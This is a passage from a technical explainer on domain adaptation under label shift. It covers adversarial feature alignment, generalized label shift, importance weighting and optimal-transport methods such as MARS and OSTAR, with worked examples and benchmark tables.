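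Label errors also distort the weights. In the hospital example, suppose that 20% of the source labels in each class are wrong. The apparent positive rates become 68% and 32% instead of 80% and 20%. If 62% of target results are positive, the estimated prior is (0.62 − 0.32) / (0.68 − 0.32) = 0.83, although it should be 0.70. The class weights become 1.67 and 0.33.

Yu and colleagues correct this with a matrix Q that contains the probability of each recorded label given each true one. Multiplying the distorted weights by Q gives the correct weights:

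0.8 × 1.67 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 1.4

0.2 × 1.67 + 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.6

With Q estimated from the data, this correction raised accuracy in hallway 2 from 44.0% to 60.5%. In hallway 3, accuracy reached only 33.9%, close to the 33.5% of domain-invariant projection. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results between devices to the linear projection, which they consider too simple for complex signals. They also developed a version that matches the features inside a neural network.

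## Seeking a representation in which each class looks the same

A neural network can learn a representation Z = g(X), a function of the raw features that is more flexible than a linear projection. Ideally, each class would have the same distribution of Z in both domains. The classes can't be compared directly without target labels, so early methods of this kind matched the overall distribution P(Z) across domains, as domain-invariant projection does. When the class priors differ, matching P(Z) conflicts with accurate classification.

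### Why matching all the features fails when priors differ

The domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN (Ganin et al., 2016), is a widely used method of this kind. It trains three networks together: an encoder that computes Z from X, a classifier that predicts the class from Z, and a discriminator that predicts whether Z comes from the source or the target. Each training step changes the encoder so that the classifier does better on the source and the discriminator does worse. If the best possible discriminator is no better than chance, P(Z) is the same in both domains.

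*On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Li, Murias and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with images of the digits 0 and 1, where the source has 90% zeros and the target has 90% ones. Anyone who can read the digits can guess the domain with 90% accuracy by answering "source" for a zero and "target" for a one. Features that reduce the discriminator to 50% accuracy therefore can't also identify the digits reliably in both domains.

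Counting gives the exact cost. Suppose that 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients are infected, and that P(Z) is the same in both domains. Any classifier based on Z must then label the same share of patients as infected in each. Call this share q. At least |q − 0.5| of the source patients and |q − 0.9| of the target patients are misclassified, so

ε_S + ε_T ≥ |q − 0.5| + |q − 0.9| ≥ 0.4

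where ε_S and ε_T are the source and target error rates. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the source has q = 0.5 and is wrong for at least 40% of target patients. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, prove this last case for any two priors. If the match is imperfect, and the probability of any set of Z values differs between the domains by at most δ, the minimum total error is 0.4 − δ.

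Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation with these priors and two normally distributed classes. DANN classified 59.1% of target cases correctly, close to the 60% ceiling for a classifier with no source errors. The source-only classifier reached 89.4%. They then adapted from MNIST to USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The source had equal numbers of all ten digits and the target had only 0 to 4, which sets the ceiling at 50%. DANN reached 50.0% and the source-only classifier 74.3%. When the target contained all ten digits, DANN reached 78.5% and the source-only classifier 66.7%.

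### The Jensen–Shannon bound

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, derived a more general lower bound from the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

D_JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Measured in bits, D_JS ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, d_JS, is a proper distance and obeys the triangle inequality.

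The proof goes from the source classes to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and finally to the target classes:

1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two class priors is at most the sum of the distances along these three steps.
2. The distance between the source and target predictions is at most the distance between P_S(Z) and P_T(Z), because computing a prediction from Z can't make two distributions easier to tell apart.
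3. Within a domain, the distance between the true and predicted class frequencies is at most the square root of the error rate.

Rearranging and squaring gives

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − d_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z))]²

provided that the bracket is not negative. Zhao and colleagues proved this for two classes. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number. Giving each domain its own encoder doesn't help, because the proof only uses the distributions of Z.

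With perfect alignment, the two bounds on the total error compare as follows:

| Source prior | Target prior | Counting | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Under perfect alignment, counting always gives at least twice the Jensen–Shannon value. For priors of 0.5 and 0.9, assuming no source errors strengthens the Jensen–Shannon result to 0.147, still well below the 0.40 from counting. The advantage of the Jensen–Shannon result is that it uses the same measure as the training, since the loss of the best possible discriminator is a simple function of D_JS.

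Neither bound rules out failure when the priors are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which source readings are uniform between −1 and 0 and target readings between 1 and 2. The positive class is the upper half of the source range but the lower half of the target range, so the rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both domains. An encoder that adds 1 to the source readings and subtracts 1 from the target readings aligns the features exactly, but it maps each domain's positives onto the other's negatives. At each value of Z, any classifier based on Z is then wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1.

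Zhao and colleagues tested DANN on the digit-image datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN. They found that its target accuracy rose quickly and then gradually declined, while its accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline is consistent with the theory, because class frequencies differed between the datasets, but mismatched classes, as in the interval example, could also have contributed.

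### Generalized label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues replaced the requirement of an equal P(Z) with generalized label shift (GLS). A representation Z = g(X) satisfies GLS if

P_S(Z | Y=y) = P_T(Z | Y=y) for every class y

Ordinary label shift is the special case of generalized label shift (GLS) in which Z = X. Gong and colleagues' conditional invariant components satisfy GLS with a linear g. GLS can hold even when the domains have different class priors. For example, if the features determine the class without error, a perfect classifier's output satisfies GLS, but its overall distribution must differ between domains with different priors.

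Two quantities determine how well a classifier transfers. BER, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the balanced error rate, is the largest error rate in any source class. (The term more often means the average over classes.) The conditional error gap, Δ, is the largest change between domains in the probability of mistaking one given class for another. With k classes, they proved that

|ε_S − ε_T| ≤ ‖P_S(Y) − P_T(Y)‖₁ × BER + 2(k − 1) Δ

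where the first factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the class priors. Under GLS, Δ is zero, because classes with the same distribution of Z have the same pattern of mistakes. Each domain's error rate is then a weighted average of the same class error rates, so

ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 BER

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of infected patients and wrongly flags 2% of uninfected ones. If GLS holds and the prior probability of infection is 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target, the classifier's error is 6.0% in the source and 9.2% in the target. The gap is 3.2 percentage points, and the bound allows 0.8 × 10 = 8. The term with Δ is much looser when there are many classes. With 31 classes, a Δ of 1% adds 60 percentage points to the bound.

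GLS alone does not guarantee accuracy. A constant representation, which gives every case the same Z, satisfies GLS for any pair of domains. A classifier built on that representation predicts the same class for every case, so BER is 1 and the joint bound is 2, which is no restriction. The classification loss is therefore essential, as was the information-preserving term in Gong and colleagues' objective.

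### When reweighted matching implies GLS

Testing GLS directly would require target labels, but GLS has a consequence that involves only P_T(Z):

P_T(Z) = Σ_y w_y P_S(Z, Y=y), with w_y = P_T(Y=y) / P_S(Y=y)

If each class has the same distribution of Z in both domains, the target features must match the source features after each source class is reweighted by its prior ratio. The converse needs an extra assumption. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use a clustering condition, under which the space of Z divides into one region per class and every case of a class, from either domain, lies in that class's region.

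If this condition holds and every class occurs in the target, matching with the true weights implies GLS. Inside the region for class y, both sides of the equation contain only cases of that class, so

P_T(Y=y) P_T(Z | Y=y) = w_y P_S(Y=y) P_S(Z | Y=y)

Since w_y P_S(Y=y) equals P_T(Y=y), the two class-conditional distributions must be equal.

Source labels can confirm that the source classes occupy separate regions. Nothing in the available data can confirm that the target cases of each class lie in the right one. An approximate version of the theorem makes this dependence explicit. It bounds the largest difference between the domains in any class's distribution of Z by

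[w_max ε_S + ε_T + √(8 D_JS)] / γ

where D_JS compares the reweighted source features with the target features, w_max is the largest class weight and γ is the frequency of the rarest target class. Even with a perfect match and no source errors, the bound is ε_T / γ. If the rarest class makes up 10% of the target and the target error is 2%, the class distributions can still differ by up to 20%.

### Importance-weighted adversarial training

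The weights w are unknown, so the algorithm estimates them during training:

1. It starts with every class weight equal to 1.
2. For each batch of source and target examples, it trains the discriminator to distinguish the domains and the encoder to make this harder. Each source example's discriminator loss is multiplied by the weight of its class.
3. It also trains the encoder and classifier on the source labels, multiplying each example's loss by 1 / (k P_S(Y=y)).
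4. During the epoch, which is one pass of training, it averages the classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate the source confusion matrix C and the target prediction frequencies μ.
5. At the end of the epoch, it applies a constrained form of the confusion-matrix estimator. This finds the w that minimizes ‖μ − Cw‖², with no negative weights and implied priors that add up to 1. The average of this solution and the old weights becomes the new w, and the next epoch begins.

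For a batch of s source and s target examples, the loss in step 2 is

−(1/s) Σ_i [w(y_i) log d(g(x_i)) + log(1 − d(g(x'_i)))]

where x_i and x'_i are the i-th source and target examples, and d is the discriminator's probability that an example comes from the source. The weights in step 3 don't depend on the target prior. They give each source class equal influence, which lowers the average class error rate and usually also the largest one. If the classes still overlap in Z, though, the best target classifier would favour the classes that are common in the target, and this loss ignores that.

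The 2020 experiments covered 21 tasks from four groups of datasets. They included digits, objects (Office-31 and Office-Home) and Visda, which requires transfer from synthetic to real images. Tachet des Combes and colleagues ran the original datasets, in which the classes are fairly balanced, and also subsampled versions that kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. The image differences between the domains remained, so both P(Y) and P(X|Y) changed. Average accuracies, in per cent, were:

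| Tasks | No adaptation | DANN | Weighted DANN | Weighted DANN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, subsampled | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| Visda | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| Visda, subsampled | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-31 | 77.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Office-Home, subsampled | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

On Visda, subsampling reduced DANN's gain over no adaptation from 13.5 percentage points to 3.8, while the weighted version still gained 11.2. Using the true weights instead of estimated ones added at most 3.3 points in these tasks, so the estimated weights gave much of the benefit of the true ones.

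A further test used 100 digit tasks with random subsets of the classes in one domain. Weighted DANN beat DANN on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and its lead grew with the difference between the priors. The weights helped less in a conditional version of DANN, whose discriminator also receives the classifier's predictions. They improved it by 2.3 points on average, and the weighted version did better on 94 of the 100 tasks.

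Nearly all the improvement came from weighting the discriminator loss. On the subsampled digits, adding the true weights to this loss alone raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while changing only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%.

Each score is the best target accuracy reached during a training run, which a user without target labels could not identify. Reporting the best accuracy raises all the scores, and it probably helped plain DANN most, because its accuracy fell as training continued. The developers ran these tests themselves, and Garg and colleagues later ran an independent comparison in RLSbench.

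### The circularity objection

The proof that the confusion-matrix estimate equals the true w assumes GLS, so it applies only after the encoder has matched the classes. But matching them requires the true w. An earlier method by Li and colleagues, which estimates the target prior by matching class averages of the learned features, has the same problem. Its consistency theorem assumes that P(Z|Y) is already the same in both domains.

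The estimator can therefore keep returning wrong weights. Suppose that some weights w', right or wrong, make the reweighted source features match the target features exactly. Predictions computed from those features then match too, so μ = Cw', and if C is invertible, the estimator returns w' unchanged. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove this for a classifier with no source errors, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't guarantee convergence to the true weights.

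Suppose again that the prior probability of infection is 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target, and that the classifier makes no errors on the source. If the encoder aligned the features completely while the weights were still 1, 40% of target patients would be infected but look like uninfected source patients in Z. The classifier would label half of the target patients as infected, so the estimated weights would stay at 1.

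The weights can improve while alignment is incomplete. Suppose that after one epoch the classifier is right for 80% of the target patients in each class. It then labels 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of target patients as infected, and averaging this with the initial 50% moves the implied prior to 62%, which is closer to the true 90%. If the encoder then aligned the features completely, the estimate would stay at 62% and at least 28% of target patients would be misclassified. The outcome depends on how accurate the early predictions are and how quickly the encoder aligns the features. In the subsampled digit experiment, the estimated weights moved steadily towards the true ones without quite reaching them.

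Tachet des Combes and colleagues address this circularity with the clustering condition. They accept that it may seem strong, but point out that it fits the aim of accurate classification, because a perfect classifier needs separate class regions. If the classifier assigns each region to the right class, the true target prior can be calculated from its predictions, which removes the circularity. However, that classifier already labels every target case correctly, so the condition assumes much of what adaptation is meant to achieve.

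Kirchmeyer and colleagues object that GLS is "hardly guaranteed" for a learned representation, because the theorem requires matching with the true target prior, which is unknown. They add that training on source labels can separate the source classes, but separating the target classes is harder to ensure without labels. Their method keeps a trained encoder fixed and assumes clusters only in the source, although it needs other assumptions about how the classes correspond. They are right that GLS is not guaranteed, but the experiments show that the weighted algorithm can work well without that guarantee.

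### Requiring only that the source cover the target

Wu and colleagues avoid estimating w by relaxing the match itself. Their asymmetrically relaxed alignment requires only that

P_T(z) / P_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

so the target features must lie where the source has features, but can be more or less common there. Setting β = 0 restores exact matching. With priors of 0.5 and 0.9, a perfect classifier needs β of at least 0.9 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.8.

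One way to train with this condition is to match the target to only part of the source. In each batch, the algorithm uses the discriminator to rank the source examples by how much they resemble target examples, then keeps the top 1 / (1 + β) for the comparison. With β = 1, half of the source examples can lack a counterpart in the target. Wu and colleagues also derived relaxed versions of the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance.

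In the simulation where DANN reached 59.1% accuracy, all five relaxed versions reached at least 99.5% with β = 4. With β = 2, four of them did, while the fifth averaged 66.4% and varied widely between runs. With β = 0.5, results ranged from 45.7% to 99.9%. If the condition held exactly at β = 0.5, a classifier with no source errors could not exceed 85%, so the best runs must have violated the condition or made source errors.

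In the transfer from MNIST to USPS, the ranking method with β = 4 gave these accuracies:

| Digits in the target | Source-only | DANN | Relaxed, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| All ten | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |

The relaxed method avoided DANN's large losses, but with the digits 5 to 9 it was barely better than no adaptation. With β = 1, which is just large enough for this shift, it reached only 49.1% in that case. Choosing β requires at least a rough idea of how far the priors have moved.

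Relaxing the condition also allows additional incorrect solutions. With a balanced source and β = 0.8, the encoder could place all infected target patients with the uninfected source patients and vice versa. The relaxed condition would still hold and the source error could be zero, but every target prediction would be wrong.

Wu and colleagues exclude such swaps by assuming that the target consists of connected groups, each of which contains a single class and overlaps the source. Their example is a source with small and medium cats and dogs and a target with medium and large ones. A continuous encoder can't split a connected group between two separate regions. If it separates the source classes and maps target cases only to regions that contain source cases, it must keep the large dogs with the medium dogs, whose class is known from the source labels. The target error is then zero if the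 source error is zero.

For imperfect cases, they prove that

ε_T ≤ (1 + β) ε_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β) δ₂ + δ₃

Here δ₁ is the share of target cases where the ratio condition may fail, and δ₂ is the share of source cases outside the separated class regions. Both can be estimated without target labels. Checking δ₃, the share of target cases with no connection to source cases of the same class, requires target labels. The assumption also excludes domains that don't overlap at all, such as grey source images and coloured target images, although adversarial methods are often used for such problems.

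### Correcting the prior without a representation

Sometimes GLS makes the search for a representation unnecessary. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* considers representations that are sufficient, meaning that in each domain Z predicts the class as well as the full features X do. If such a representation satisfies GLS, the shift is factorizable, so the importance weight is a function of the class times a function of the features:

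P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = β(y) × P_T(x) / Σ_y' β(y') P_S(x, y')

Here β(y) is again the ratio of the class priors. The second factor is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compute the class probabilities:

P_T(y|x) ∝ β(y) P_S(y|x)

This is the same prior correction as under ordinary label shift, even though P(X|Y) may have changed. The paper therefore suggests that one might skip the representation and estimate the prior with EM from the source classifier's probabilities. Z does not appear in either formula, so the result holds for any sufficient representation that satisfies GLS.

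The paper argues that sufficiency is likely to hold at least approximately, because representation learning aims to preserve predictive information. But this can be tested with labels only in the source. In the earlier example of a new strain that raises two blood markers equally in infected patients, the difference A − B satisfies GLS. However, the sum A + B also helps identify infected patients in the target, so the difference alone is not sufficient there, and correcting the prior would not give the right probabilities.

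The formula also requires the source to cover the target in the original features. In Li and colleagues' digit images, the source is grey and the target is coloured. The shape of a digit might be a sufficient representation, but few if any source images resemble the coloured ones, so the data don't determine P_S(y|x) for the coloured images. EM could replace representation learning when the domains overlap, but not in problems like this one, where the representation has to create the overlap.

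## Matching classes across domains by optimal transport

One can match each source class to a group of target cases without learning features in which the two domains coincide. This requires an assumption about how classes move between domains, usually that the correct pairing has the smallest total distance. Optimal transport provides both a distance between groups and a way to find the pairing that minimizes this total.

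### The Wasserstein distance

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution's mass onto another at the lowest total cost. The traditional picture is a pile of sand that has to fill a hole of a different shape. Suppose that source case i has mass a_i, target case j has mass b_j, and moving one unit of mass from i to j costs c_ij. A transport plan is a table of amounts P_ij, and the best plan minimizes

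Σ_i Σ_j P_ij c_ij, where Σ_j P_ij = a_i, Σ_i P_ij = b_j and no P_ij is negative.

If the cost is the distance between two cases raised to the power p, the p-th root of the minimum cost is the Wasserstein distance W_p. For source readings 9 and 11 and target readings 7 and 13, the best plan moves 9 to 7 and 11 to 13, so W₁ is 2. If a class moves by 10 units without changing shape, W₁ is 10, and each unit of movement back reduces it by 1. This is an advantage over the MMD with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which hardly changes when the distributions are that far apart.

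W₁ has a second definition that suits neural networks. It is the largest amount by which the source average of a function v can exceed its target average, provided v changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. In training, a network called the critic approximates the best v and replaces DANN's discriminator.

### Ordinary transport when class frequencies differ

The simplest method gives every source case the same mass, computes the optimal transport plan, and labels each target case with the class that supplies most of its mass. If 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients are infected, at least 40% of the mass must go from uninfected source patients to infected target patients, however well the features separate the classes.

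Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, measured the effect on cell types by transferring labels from RNA sequencing of separated cells to gene measurements from intact tissue. Transport correctly labeled only 5% of the endothelial cells, which were rare in the source, although every endothelial label it gave was correct. It correctly labeled 95% of the cells in the largest class, but only 19% of the labels for that class were correct. In 30 of 33 observations of such under-supplied classes, the missed cells were assigned mainly to the largest source class. They were never assigned mainly to the nearest one.

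The remedy is to give each source class a total mass equal to its frequency in the target. Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues tried this with the true frequencies and with several estimates. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over classes:

| Class frequencies used | Cell data | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Source frequencies | 0.322 | 0.359 |
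| Equal frequencies | 0.512 | 0.396 |
| Confusion-matrix estimate | 0.439 | 0.421 |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 0.417 | 0.433 |
| Transport-based estimate | 0.505 | 0.434 |
| Vote of the nearest source cases | 0.556 | 0.428 |
| True target frequencies | 0.623 | 0.515 |

The confusion-matrix, maximum-likelihood and transport-based estimators all assume label shift, which a change of measuring instrument is likely to violate. On the cell data, none of them did as well as assuming equal class frequencies. On Office-Home, correcting with even the true class frequencies lowered recall for some classes that already had plenty of source cases.

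Redko and colleagues' transport-based estimator chooses the class weights that minimise the transport cost. *OT Score* (2025) reports a simulation with clusters of unequal size in which the correct weights gave the lowest cost. But whether they do depends on how far the classes have moved. Suppose source classes A and B have centres at 0 and 4, and A makes up 70% of the target. If the centres move to 1 and 6, the correct weights give a cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, and any other weights give a higher one. If both centres move by 5, to 5 and 9, the correct weights give a cost of 5, but giving all the weight to B reduces it to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2.

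### Clustering first, then assigning

Requiring every class to take exactly one target group prevents a single class from absorbing everything. Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, built a method called MARS (Match And Reweight Strategy) on this idea. It works on the representation Z as follows:

1. Divide the target cases into as many clusters as there are classes, by hierarchical clustering or by fitting a mixture of normal distributions. Record each cluster's share of the cases.
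2. Compute the distance from the mean of every source class to the mean of every cluster.
3. Solve the transport problem with the same mass for every class and every cluster. The solution pairs each class with one cluster.
4. Use the cluster's share as the target prior of its class, and divide by the source prior to get the class weight.
5. Train the encoder and classifier on the weighted source loss plus a multiple of W₁ between the weighted source features and the target features.

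MARS repeats the first four steps every ten training iterations because the representation keeps changing. Because the masses in step 3 are equal, the pairing does not depend on how common the classes are. In the example with centres at 1 and 6, the clusters hold 70% and 30% of the target cases. If the source classes are equally common, the weights are 1.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

The pairing needs clusters to correspond one-to-one with classes, but unlike the confusion-matrix estimator, it does not need P(Z|Y) to be the same in both domains. This correspondence can fail if two overlapping classes form one cluster or a varied class splits into two. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues expect normal mixtures to fit poorly when there are many features or when some classes are very rare.

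### When the cheapest pairing is correct

Step 3 finds the correct pairing if no other pairing is cheaper:

Σ_y D(P_S(Z|y), P_T(Z|y)) ≤ Σ_y D(P_S(Z|y), P_T(Z|σ(y))) for every reordering σ of the classes

Here D is a distance between distributions. This condition is known as cyclical monotonicity, and the inequality has to be strict if the solution is to be unique. For source centres at 0 and 4, the costs are:

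| Target centres of A and B | Correct pairing | Swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| 3 and 1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 5 and 9 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

MARS matches the classes correctly when the centres move to 1 and 6, and swaps them when they move to 3 and 1. After a swap, A would get B's prior, and the alignment in step 5 would pull both classes towards the wrong clusters. Squared distances break the tie in the last row, because the correct pairing then totals 50 and the swapped pairing 82. With one feature and squared distances, the pairing with the smallest total always keeps the centres in order, so the condition holds exactly when the classes have kept their order.

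With more features, the pairing is correct if each class's new position is closer to its old position than any other class's new position is. Squared distances between means also give the correct pairing if all the means move by the same distance in the same direction. Rotation can produce a wrong pairing. If four classes lie at the corners of a square and the square turns by more than 45 degrees about its centre, optimal transport matches each class with its neighbour.

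*Connecting adversarial attacks and optimal transport for domain adaptation* (2022) notes that, in practice, source and target samples with the same label are not always closest to each other, so transport maps some samples to the wrong class. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their condition because doing so requires target labels.

They also argue that, under this condition, reducing W₁ to zero in step 5 makes each class's distributions match across domains. Their proof treats each class distribution as a single point, but the training measures the distance between mixtures of classes, where the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose source readings are between 0 and 1 for uninfected patients and between 3 and 4 for infected patients, and the two classes are equally common. In the target, 10% of each class has readings typical of the other class. The mixture is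 unchanged, so W₁ is zero, and the correct pairing still requires by far the least transport. Yet both class distributions have changed, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong for 10% of target patients.

MARS was still the most consistent method in the 2021 experiments, which covered 34 image-classification settings. With hierarchical clustering, it was best or statistically tied for best in 21 of them. Its average rank among ten methods was 2.95, compared with 4.16 for the source-only classifier and 4.95 for the same alignment with confusion-matrix weights. In one three-class task, the class shares changed from 40%, 20% and 40% to 20%, 60% and 20%. MARS reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes) of 91.8%, compared with 78.7% with confusion-matrix weights and 81.5% without adaptation.

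MARS did worse than the source-only classifier in all three settings that went from plain MNIST digits to MNIST-M, a version with coloured, textured backgrounds. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues suggest that this change may violate their assumptions.

### A map between fixed representations

MARS uses transport to find the weights and then retrains the encoder to make the features match. Kirchmeyer and colleagues instead keep the encoder fixed and learn how to move the source classes. They call their method OSTAR, for Optimal Sample Transformation and Reweight. After training an encoder on the source labels, it learns three things together:

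- a map φ that moves each encoded source case z to φ(z)
- the target class prior π
- a classifier trained on the moved cases, with weights π(y) / P_S(y)

The target cases stay where they are, and the new classifier applies to them directly. φ is a residual network, which adds a learned correction to its input and so can easily represent a small change. In the ideal version of the problem, φ and π minimize

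Σ_y average of ‖φ(z) − z‖² over source class y

subject to Σ_y π(y) P_φ(z|y) = P_T(z)

where P_φ(z|y) is the distribution of source class y after the move. The location-scale method has the same two ingredients, a transformation and a prior, but its transformation can only stretch and shift each feature. The cost counts every class equally, so a common source class has no more influence on it than a rare one.

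The practical algorithm replaces the exact constraint with a critic's estimate of W₁. It estimates π by applying the confusion-matrix estimator to the moved source cases, so it has the same circularity as weighted adversarial training.

### OSTAR's four assumptions

Kirchmeyer and colleagues prove that the ideal problem has a unique solution, which matches every class and gives the true target prior. They assume the following:

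- Each source class occupies its own region of the representation.
- The solution φ moves each source class onto exactly one target class.
- The correct pairing of classes is the cheapest.
- The target class distributions are linearly independent.

Because the classes occupy separate regions, a single map can move each class differently. Since φ must send whole classes to whole classes, it remains only to match each source class to a target class, and the third assumption determines the correct matching. Once the classes match, the constraint becomes Σ_y (π(y) − P_T(Y=y)) P_T(z|y) = 0. The distributions P_T(z|y) are linearly independent, so π(y) = P_T(Y=y) for every class y.

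The paper states its third assumption in terms of W₂, but OSTAR minimizes W₂ squared, and the two can lead to different class pairings. Suppose class A stays still while class B moves 5 units, from one point 3 units from A to another point 3 units from A. The distances add up to 0 + 5 = 5 for the correct pairing and 3 + 3 = 6 for the swap. When the distances are squared, the totals are 25 for the correct pairing and only 18 for the swap. The theorem therefore needs the assumption in its squared form.

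The second assumption is strong because it concerns the solution as well as the data. In the earlier example, a mild new strain made half of the infected target patients look uninfected. Leaving all source cases in place with the wrong prior then satisfies OSTAR's constraint at zero transport cost. The theorem doesn't apply there because φ has not moved the infected source class onto the infected target class. Kirchmeyer and colleagues concede that a source class may split across several target classes in practice.

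Both teams describe their assumptions as more general than those of the 2013 method, but neither set includes the other. Theirs are more general in that OSTAR lets a class change shape and the linear-independence condition is weaker. But if the class centres move from 0 and 4 to 3 and 1, the distance assumption fails, while a location-scale transformation can easily represent the move. The swap is identifiable under the 2013 theorem if the two classes have distinctive correlations between features.

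The distance assumption settles some cases that the location-scale condition leaves open. In the example with a single normally distributed blood marker, two explanations fitted the target equally well. The transport cost, summed over the two classes, is 4 + 36 = 40 if the classes keep their order and 200 + 40 = 240 if they change places. (This calculation uses a separate map for each class because the two normal distributions overlap.) The penalty of Gong and colleagues was lower for the swap in some units, but changing units multiplies both transport costs by the same factor, so keeping the order has the lower transport cost in any units. Transport gives the wrong answer if the classes have in fact changed places.

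### Balanced accuracies

Kirchmeyer and colleagues re-implemented the competing methods in 2021 and compared them on datasets with altered class frequencies. The balanced accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 75.1 | 42.5 | 74.5 | 50.6 |
| DANN | 89.9 | 47.6 | 76.1 | 50.9 |
| Wasserstein alignment, confusion-matrix weights | 93.2 | 50.7 | 77.3 | 54.9 |
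| MARS, hierarchical clustering | 93.8 | 51.9 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| MARS, normal mixtures | 91.9 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| OSTAR | 88.4 | 49.1 | 76.2 | 54.6 |
| OSTAR with information maximization | 96.7 | 58.8 | 82.6 | 59.5 |
| Wasserstein alignment, true weights | 96.4 | 55.8 | 81.1 | 58.0 |

OSTAR improved on the source-only classifier everywhere, but it did worse than both versions of MARS. It outperformed them only with an additional step called information maximization. MARS did best with normal mixtures on three of the four datasets, but in one digit task this version took 2,769 seconds, compared with 73 for hierarchical clustering and 90 for OSTAR with the extra step.

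The transport cost helps somewhat. On the most unequal version of the MNIST-to-USPS task, OSTAR without information maximization reached 85.2% with no penalty on movement and 88.6% with the chosen penalty. The source-only classifier reached 86.7%, so the unpenalized map lowered the score.

### Information maximization

Information maximization adds two terms to the training loss, both computed from predictions on the target cases. One rewards confident predictions, which moves the class boundaries away from dense groups of cases. The other pushes the average prediction towards equal class frequencies, so that the classifier doesn't put every case in one class. OSTAR first applies both terms to the classifier alone and then retrains the encoder as well. The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover either term, and it assumes a fixed encoder.

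The push towards equal frequencies matters for these comparisons. In the VisDA and Office tasks, the researchers removed images from half of the source classes and left the target fairly balanced, so equal frequencies were close to the true target frequencies. In the digit tasks, they made the target unequal. In the most unequal version, one digit made up 7% of the target and another 22%.

In reply to the concern that the extra step explains OSTAR's lead, the paper's ablations add the same step to competing methods:

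| Task | MARS, clustering | With the step | Confusion-matrix weights | With the step | OSTAR | With the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA, altered source | 51.9 | 57.1 | 50.7 | 57.6 | 49.1 | 58.8 |
| MNIST → USPS, most unequal | 95.1 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 91.7 | 88.6 | 96.1 |
| USPS → MNIST, most unequal | 91.5 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 84.9 | 97.1 |

On VisDA, the step helped every method, and OSTAR's lead over the best competitor shrank to 1.2 percentage points. The digit tasks are better evidence for OSTAR, because the assumption of equal class frequencies was wrong there and OSTAR still gained 7 to 13 points. A measure of the error in its estimated priors also fell, from 12.8 to 0.7 in one direction and from 21.6 to 0.8 in the other. The ablations never remove the equal-frequency term by itself, so the term's effect in the VisDA and Office tasks is unknown.

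Kirchmeyer and colleagues also bound OSTAR's target error by its error on the moved source cases plus two Wasserstein distances. The proof relies on the same step as MARS, from matched mixtures to matched classes. In the example where 10% of each class has the other class's readings, every term in the bound can be zero while the target error is 10%.

### Missing and extra classes

One-to-one pairing fails when the target lacks some source classes, because every source class must still be matched to a target cluster. Unbalanced transport replaces the exact mass constraints with penalties, so a class with no counterpart can send very little mass. *Partial Distribution Alignment via Adaptive Optimal Transport* (2025) likewise aligns only part of the mass, on the grounds that moving all of it tends to pair dissimilar cases.

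*Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared ordinary and unbalanced transport on portrait photographs with two classes, one of which made up 63% of the source. When either class was missing from the target, ordinary transport made the classifier less accurate than it was without adaptation, and unbalanced transport was more robust. But relaxing the mass requirements helps less than knowing the target prior. In the Office-Home experiments of Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues, the loosest penalty raised recall by 21 percentage points for classes with too little source mass, while using the true class frequencies raised it by 37.

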